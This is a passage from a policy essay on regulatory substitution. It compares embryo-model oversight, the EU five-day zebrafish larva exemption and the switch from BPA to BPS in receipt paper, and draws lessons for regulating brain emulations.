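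Clark and colleagues, a working group the society had asked to re-examine its guidelines, recommended reviewing every human model that has a three-dimensional, embryo-like organisation, regardless of which tissues it lacks. The table shows how this would change the treatment of several models.

| Model | What it contains | Oversight in 2021 | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trophoblast organoid | Supporting tissue only | Exempt | Exempt |
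| Micropatterned colony | A flat layer of organised cells | Report | Exempt |
| Gastruloid | Body-forming cells, without hypoblast or trophoblast | Report | Full review |
| Peri-gastruloid | Body-forming cells and one of the two supporting tissues | Report | Full review |
| Blastoid | Body-forming cells and both supporting tissues | Full review | Full review |

The gastruloid shows why the old distinction failed. It lacks the tissues that normally send chemical signals to the developing embryo, but scientists can add those signals to the dish, and the gastruloid can then form complex structures. The missing tissues were a poor guide to what the model could do. A rule that exempted brain models without certain circuits could have the same problem. Engineers could train a model to perform the missing function, and the exemption would then cover a system much more capable than the rule-makers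 had imagined.

There is no good evidence that anyone left out trophoblast to avoid committee review. Clark and colleagues describe scientists finding more efficient ways to make complex models, and efficiency would be reason enough even without a rule. The case is therefore more useful for judging how to write a rule than for predicting how many laboratories would evade one. A better test of motive would compare laboratories that had slow or strict committees with those that had quick ones. If avoidance mattered, the first group should have made more of the incomplete models.

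The society largely adopted the recommendations. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, think the change makes it much less likely that a worrying model will escape review, but they still see problems. The guidelines don't link their limits to explicit ethical principles, and committees could give too much weight to animal experiments. Committees also usually review one study at a time, so a laboratory could develop supporting tissue in one exempt study and a model of the womb lining in another, then combine them. Lewis and Holm suggest that scientists should have to consult the committee when they plan a step that would make a model more complete, without needing full approval for all the earlier work.

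An emulation project could divide its work in the same way. One team might emulate a mouse's cortex and another its hypothalamus and brainstem, and both models might seem unlikely to suffer. A regulator would mainly need to watch for plans to connect the two.

The fourth problem is that the guidelines still exempt models of a "specific" stage or structure. Lewis and Holm point out that a gastruloid could arguably qualify for this exemption, even though the working group wanted it to get full review. They propose asking whether scientists designed the model to show the organisation or milestones of an embryo. This would help, but a scientist's stated purpose can also be vague. An emulation rule based on whether a model was "meant" to be a whole mouse would lead to the same disputes.

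The new guidelines also require scientists to explain why a less complex model would not serve their purpose. This is sensible for embryo models, because nobody loses anything if a simpler one answers the question just as well. But the same requirement could do harm if a regulator copied it for emulation, because it would encourage every laboratory to build a lossy model. A project that wanted to preserve a person's values could justify its extra detail, but a laboratory that wanted a navigation system could not.

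### Zebrafish larvae younger than five days

Directive 2010/63/EU, the European law on animal research, protects vertebrates, but it covers larvae only once they can feed independently. Young zebrafish live off their yolk at first. According to *Zebrafish*, a set of recommendations on keeping the animals, protection starts 120 hours after fertilisation at 28.5°C. The temperature matters because fish develop more slowly in cooler water.

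*Exploration of novel heterofused 1,2,4-triazine derivative in colorectal cancer*, which describes tests of a possible cancer drug, explains the reasoning. A larva that hunts for food must perceive its surroundings in a way that goes beyond simple reflexes, which suggests that its nervous system is mature enough to control behaviour. The rule thus uses hunting, which people can observe, as a stand-in for the capacity for pain, which they can't. This is probably better than choosing a number of days arbitrarily, but a larva's capacity for pain is unlikely to change much between hour 119 and hour 121.

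Scientists do use the exemption. In *Anti–Inflammatory and Antioxidant Properties of the Ethanol Extract of Clerodendrum Cyrtophyllum Turcz*, a study of a plant extract, a team caused inflammation in hatched larvae with copper sulfate, ended every experiment at 120 hours and needed no authorisation. *A novel quinazolinone insulin receptor inhibitor*, a 2026 study in Poland, involved injecting embryos and larvae between 48 and 120 hours old without a licence. *Investigating the Role of Zebrafish Retinoschisin Homologs Rs1a and Rs1b*, a Dutch study of the developing eye, used larvae up to five days old and needed no ethical approval.

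Some of these teams may have stopped at five days because of the law, but a few papers can't show how common this is. Scientists mention the exemption when they rely on it, so a search for papers that mention it will find experiments that ended within five days. A team that kept its fish for three weeks would have obtained a licence and mentioned the licence instead.

The EU's animal research statistics count only protected animals, so there is also no official total for the younger larvae. Even a large and rising total would not show that the law had caused the increase, because young zebrafish are convenient for other reasons. They are transparent and tiny. In the cancer-drug study, researchers could put 10 to 12 eggs in each small well of a plastic plate and add the drug to the liquid. A laboratory in a country with no animal research law might choose them for the same reasons.

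The law's effect would show up most clearly in when experiments end. If many more ended shortly before 120 hours than shortly after, and laboratories under a different age limit showed no such pattern, it would be reasonable to attribute the pattern to the rule. *Diving into drug-screening*, a guide to testing antimicrobial drugs on zebrafish, says that how long scientists can experiment on unprotected embryos depends on national regulations. Such a comparison between countries might therefore be possible, but nobody is known to have made it.

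The substitution limits what researchers can learn, though only modestly for most purposes. Zebrafish become male or female several weeks after fertilisation, so a test on five-day-old larvae can't show whether a drug affects the sexes differently. It also can't show much about ageing or adult behaviour. Researchers would have to use older fish and seek approval to study any of these, but they could use the larvae if they only wanted to know whether a drug was poisonous.

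Regulators have not tried to close this gap, because they see it as a benefit. *Diving into drug-screening* explains that work on the embryonic stages counts as replacing animals or refining their treatment, since embryos probably suffer less than adults or not at all. If that is true, the law should encourage the switch to younger fish, but if young larvae can suffer about as much as older ones, the law has encouraged scientists to use large numbers of animals that nobody has to count.

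This exemption could matter directly for emulation, since the larval zebrafish may be one of the first animals emulated. Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, an emulated four-day-old larva would need no protection in Europe. A laboratory that wanted to avoid the paperwork could therefore emulate a slightly younger fish without making the emulation any less faithful.

### Bisphenol A and its close relatives

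The best figures on substitution come from till receipts. Receipt paper is coated with a colourless dye and a second chemical, called a developer, which react to produce text when the printer heats them. For years the usual developer was bisphenol A (BPA), which interferes with hormones and may damage fertility. France identified a risk to cashiers, who handle receipts all day, and in 2016 the EU decided to restrict BPA in receipt paper from January 2020.

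The European Chemicals Agency's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020) reports that many manufacturers then replaced BPA with bisphenol S (BPS), a chemical with a very similar structure.

| Developer | Share of EU thermal paper, 2014 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPA | 58% | 48% | 29% |
| BPS | 15% | 21% | 39% |
| Other | 27% | 31% | 32% |

The timing makes it very likely that the restriction caused most of the change. BPA's share fell by 10 percentage points over four years, then by 19 in the last year before the deadline. That year, sales of BPA paper fell by about 101,000 tonnes and sales of BPS paper rose by about 83,000. Some of these figures depend on the agency's guesses about imports, but the main European manufacturers reported an even sharper switch in their own sales, with BPA falling from 55% to 26% of their paper in 2019 and BPS rising from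 16% to 43%.

The receipt makers had known about the deadline for three years and mostly waited, which suggests that some companies will keep an old design for as long as they legally can, at least if they already know how to make the new one. In the choice model, a laboratory might instead change its design early because it expects a future rule. An emulation laboratory might have less freedom to wait, because it could not replace a half-finished brain scan in the last few months before a deadline.

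The agency also projected that BPS would reach 61% of the market by 2022, assuming that three-quarters of the remaining BPA paper would switch to BPS. TU Dresden (2025), which tested at least 99 samples of thermal paper every year from 2015 to 2024, found a more mixed outcome. BPS and another developer, Pergafast 201, were the most common from 2019, and by 2024 there was a trend towards further alternatives. BPA was probably present after 2020 only because shops still had old stock.

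Replacing BPA with BPS did not clearly make receipts safer. Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed 32 studies, 25 of which used only cells or other laboratory tests. On average, BPS had 0.32 times the oestrogen-like potency of BPA, and bisphenol F, another substitute, had 1.07 times. Receipts contained about 1.3% developer by weight with either BPA or BPS, so a naive calculation would give a BPS receipt about a third of the hormonal effect of a BPA receipt.

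That calculation understates the risk of BPS. The individual results ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 times the potency of BPA, and they don't measure how much of either chemical gets through a cashier's skin. In tests of a different hormone pathway, BPS was at least as potent as the body's own oestrogen. *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects*, a later review of dietary exposure, judged BPS probably worse than BPA for the reproductive system but less likely to damage DNA or weaken the immune system. The EU has since classified BPS as toxic to reproduction. The substitution may have reduced some risks, but it left cashiers handling a chemical with the same kind of danger.

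Rochester and Bolden call changes like this "regrettable substitutions". Part of the difficulty is that an established chemical has usually had more scrutiny than its replacement. *Neuroendocrine Disruption of Reproduction by Bisphenols and Phthalates*, a 2026 review, still describes the substitutes' effects as much less well understood than those of BPA and warns against assuming the substitutes are safer. Regulators would have a similar problem with lossy brain models, whose distress would be harder to recognise than a faithful emulation's.

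Switzerland adopted a broader rule, banning both BPA and BPS in thermal paper from 2020. The Swiss health office (Bundesamt für Gesundheit) gives results from three rounds of sampling in its report *Wirksamkeit des 2020 eingeführten Verbots von BPA und BPS in Thermopapier* (2023).

| Developer | Share of Swiss samples, 2014 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPA | 82.2% | 48.6% | 10.8% |
| BPS | 3.1% | 14.6% | 19.1% |
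| Pergafast 201 | 7.8% | 30.8% | 60.3% |

Most Swiss receipts therefore ended up using Pergafast 201, which the health office considers less dangerous than either bisphenol. Of the cases in these fields, this comes closest to a controlled experiment. Two neighbouring markets restricted the same product in the same year, and the one that left BPS legal used more of it. The comparison is imperfect because Pergafast 201 was already spreading in Switzerland before the ban. But it suggests that extending a restriction to a close substitute can push manufacturers towards a better one, if one exists.

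The Swiss ban also failed to stop the use of BPS, which became more common even after it was illegal, mostly in receipts from small shops, hotels and restaurants. The health office suggests that these businesses were using up old paper after a poor year during the pandemic, or were buying from EU suppliers who could still sell BPS. It recommends spot checks with penalties. If a country regulated lossy brain models, they would be even harder to keep out, because a laboratory can download a model from abroad in minutes.

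### Regulating the whole group

The EU has begun to assess bisphenols as a group. The European Chemicals Agency and national authorities assessed 148 of them together and recommended restrictions on 34. According to *The use of over 30 bisphenols would need to be restricted* (2022), from the French public institute Ineris, group assessment can help companies avoid replacing one bisphenol with another that is equally harmful.

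The authorities chose the 148 chemicals by structure and the 34 by evidence of harm. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Analyses of case examples* explains this difference and criticises the assessment for sorting the chemicals into smaller groups by the bridge that joins the two halves of the molecule. The bridge only adjusts the hormonal effect, which seems to depend mainly on a hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) at a particular position. People who sort brain models by an obvious feature, such as the number of neurons, could easily make a similar mistake.

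The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024) restricts chemicals in food packaging based on both their structure and evidence of harm. It defines a bisphenol as any chemical with two hydroxyphenyl groups joined by one bridging atom. It bans BPA in most food packaging, along with any other bisphenol that the EU has officially classified as a serious hazard of certain kinds, such as a cause of cancer or reproductive harm. The Commission foresaw that companies would look for substitutes and named BPS as one that might pose similar risks. Companies can apply for an exemption if they have no suitable alternative for a particular use.

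This two-part test avoids banning harmless chemicals merely because they look like BPA. But a new bisphenol stays legal until someone has gathered enough evidence to classify it. According to the Nordic report, the hazards of the 114 chemicals outside the recommended restrictions remain highly uncertain, because the assessment did not try to predict them from better-known related chemicals. The law also covers only food packaging, so it does not restrict BPS in receipts.

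A comparable rule for brain models might cover everything built from neural data, but impose strict duties only after scientists had evidence that a type of model could suffer. This would spare most harmless work. However, while chemists can measure hormonal activity by adding a chemical to cells in a dish, nobody has a similar test for sentience, so most lossy models would probably remain unclassified for years.

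### What carries over to emulation

These cases vary widely in how strongly they show that a rule changed a design.

| Case | What decided whether the rule applied | Substitute | Evidence that the rule caused the switch | Was the switch good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells | The date of the cell line | Reprogrammed adult cells | Weak | Yes, for those who object to destroying embryos |
| Embryo models | The tissues in the model | Models with missing tissues | None | Unproved |
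| Zebrafish | Independent feeding | Larvae under five days old | Suggestive | Probably, if young larvae suffer less |
| Till receipts | One named chemical | BPS | Strong | No clear safety gain |

The evidence is strongest for receipts, partly because BPS was such a close substitute for BPA. A shop could use the new paper in its old printer, and customers wouldn't notice. The choice model predicts the most switching in this situation, which resembles the drug-testing laboratory's much more than the uploading project's.

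Close substitutes cause the most trouble when a rule names a structure that is only loosely connected to the harm. BPS escaped restriction because it was not BPA, and gastruloids escaped full review because they lacked certain tissues, but neither difference removed the underlying worry. Researchers can also avoid the zebrafish rule, but only by using animals that are probably less able to suffer. If the fidelity threshold in a welfare rule tracked suffering as well as that, laboratories that deliberately stayed below it would be doing what the rule-makers wanted. The earlier example of an emulation without a cerebellum shows how badly a neuron count could track suffering.

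How quickly a substitute's shortcomings are found also depends on who they harm. Stem-cell scientists quickly discovered the faults of reprogrammed cells because their own work suffered. Paper manufacturers had less reason to investigate BPS, since any harm would fall on cashiers and customers. A company selling digital labour would be more like the paper manufacturers, because its business might not suffer if its model had no concern for strangers.

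None of these substitutes closely matches the loss of human values, however. BPS was disappointing because it kept a harmful property that regulators wanted to remove, whereas the hypothesis predicts that lossy models would lose a valuable property that regulators had not thought to protect. Young zebrafish come a little closer, because scientists can't use them to study sex differences that might matter to patients, but scientists know about this limitation and can use adults later. The cases are therefore much stronger evidence that rules can change designs than that the new designs would have worse values.

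These four cases also can't show how often substitution happens or whether to expect it in most fields. People remember BPS because the replacement was embarrassing, and reprogrammed cells because the discovery won a Nobel Prize. Laboratories that complied with a rule, or quietly closed a project, attract much less attention.

The stem-cell case is the most encouraging, but it depended on a discovery that no regulator could have ordered. Altered nuclear transfer was designed to satisfy the objectors, but they still argued about what an embryo is. Reprogramming made much of that argument unnecessary because it gave scientists the cells they wanted without the step the objectors opposed. The equivalent for emulation would be a model that cared about people but could not suffer. If compassion depends on the ability to feel distress, as the clinical evidence partly suggests, nobody will be able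 to build such a model by copying a human brain and leaving out the distress.
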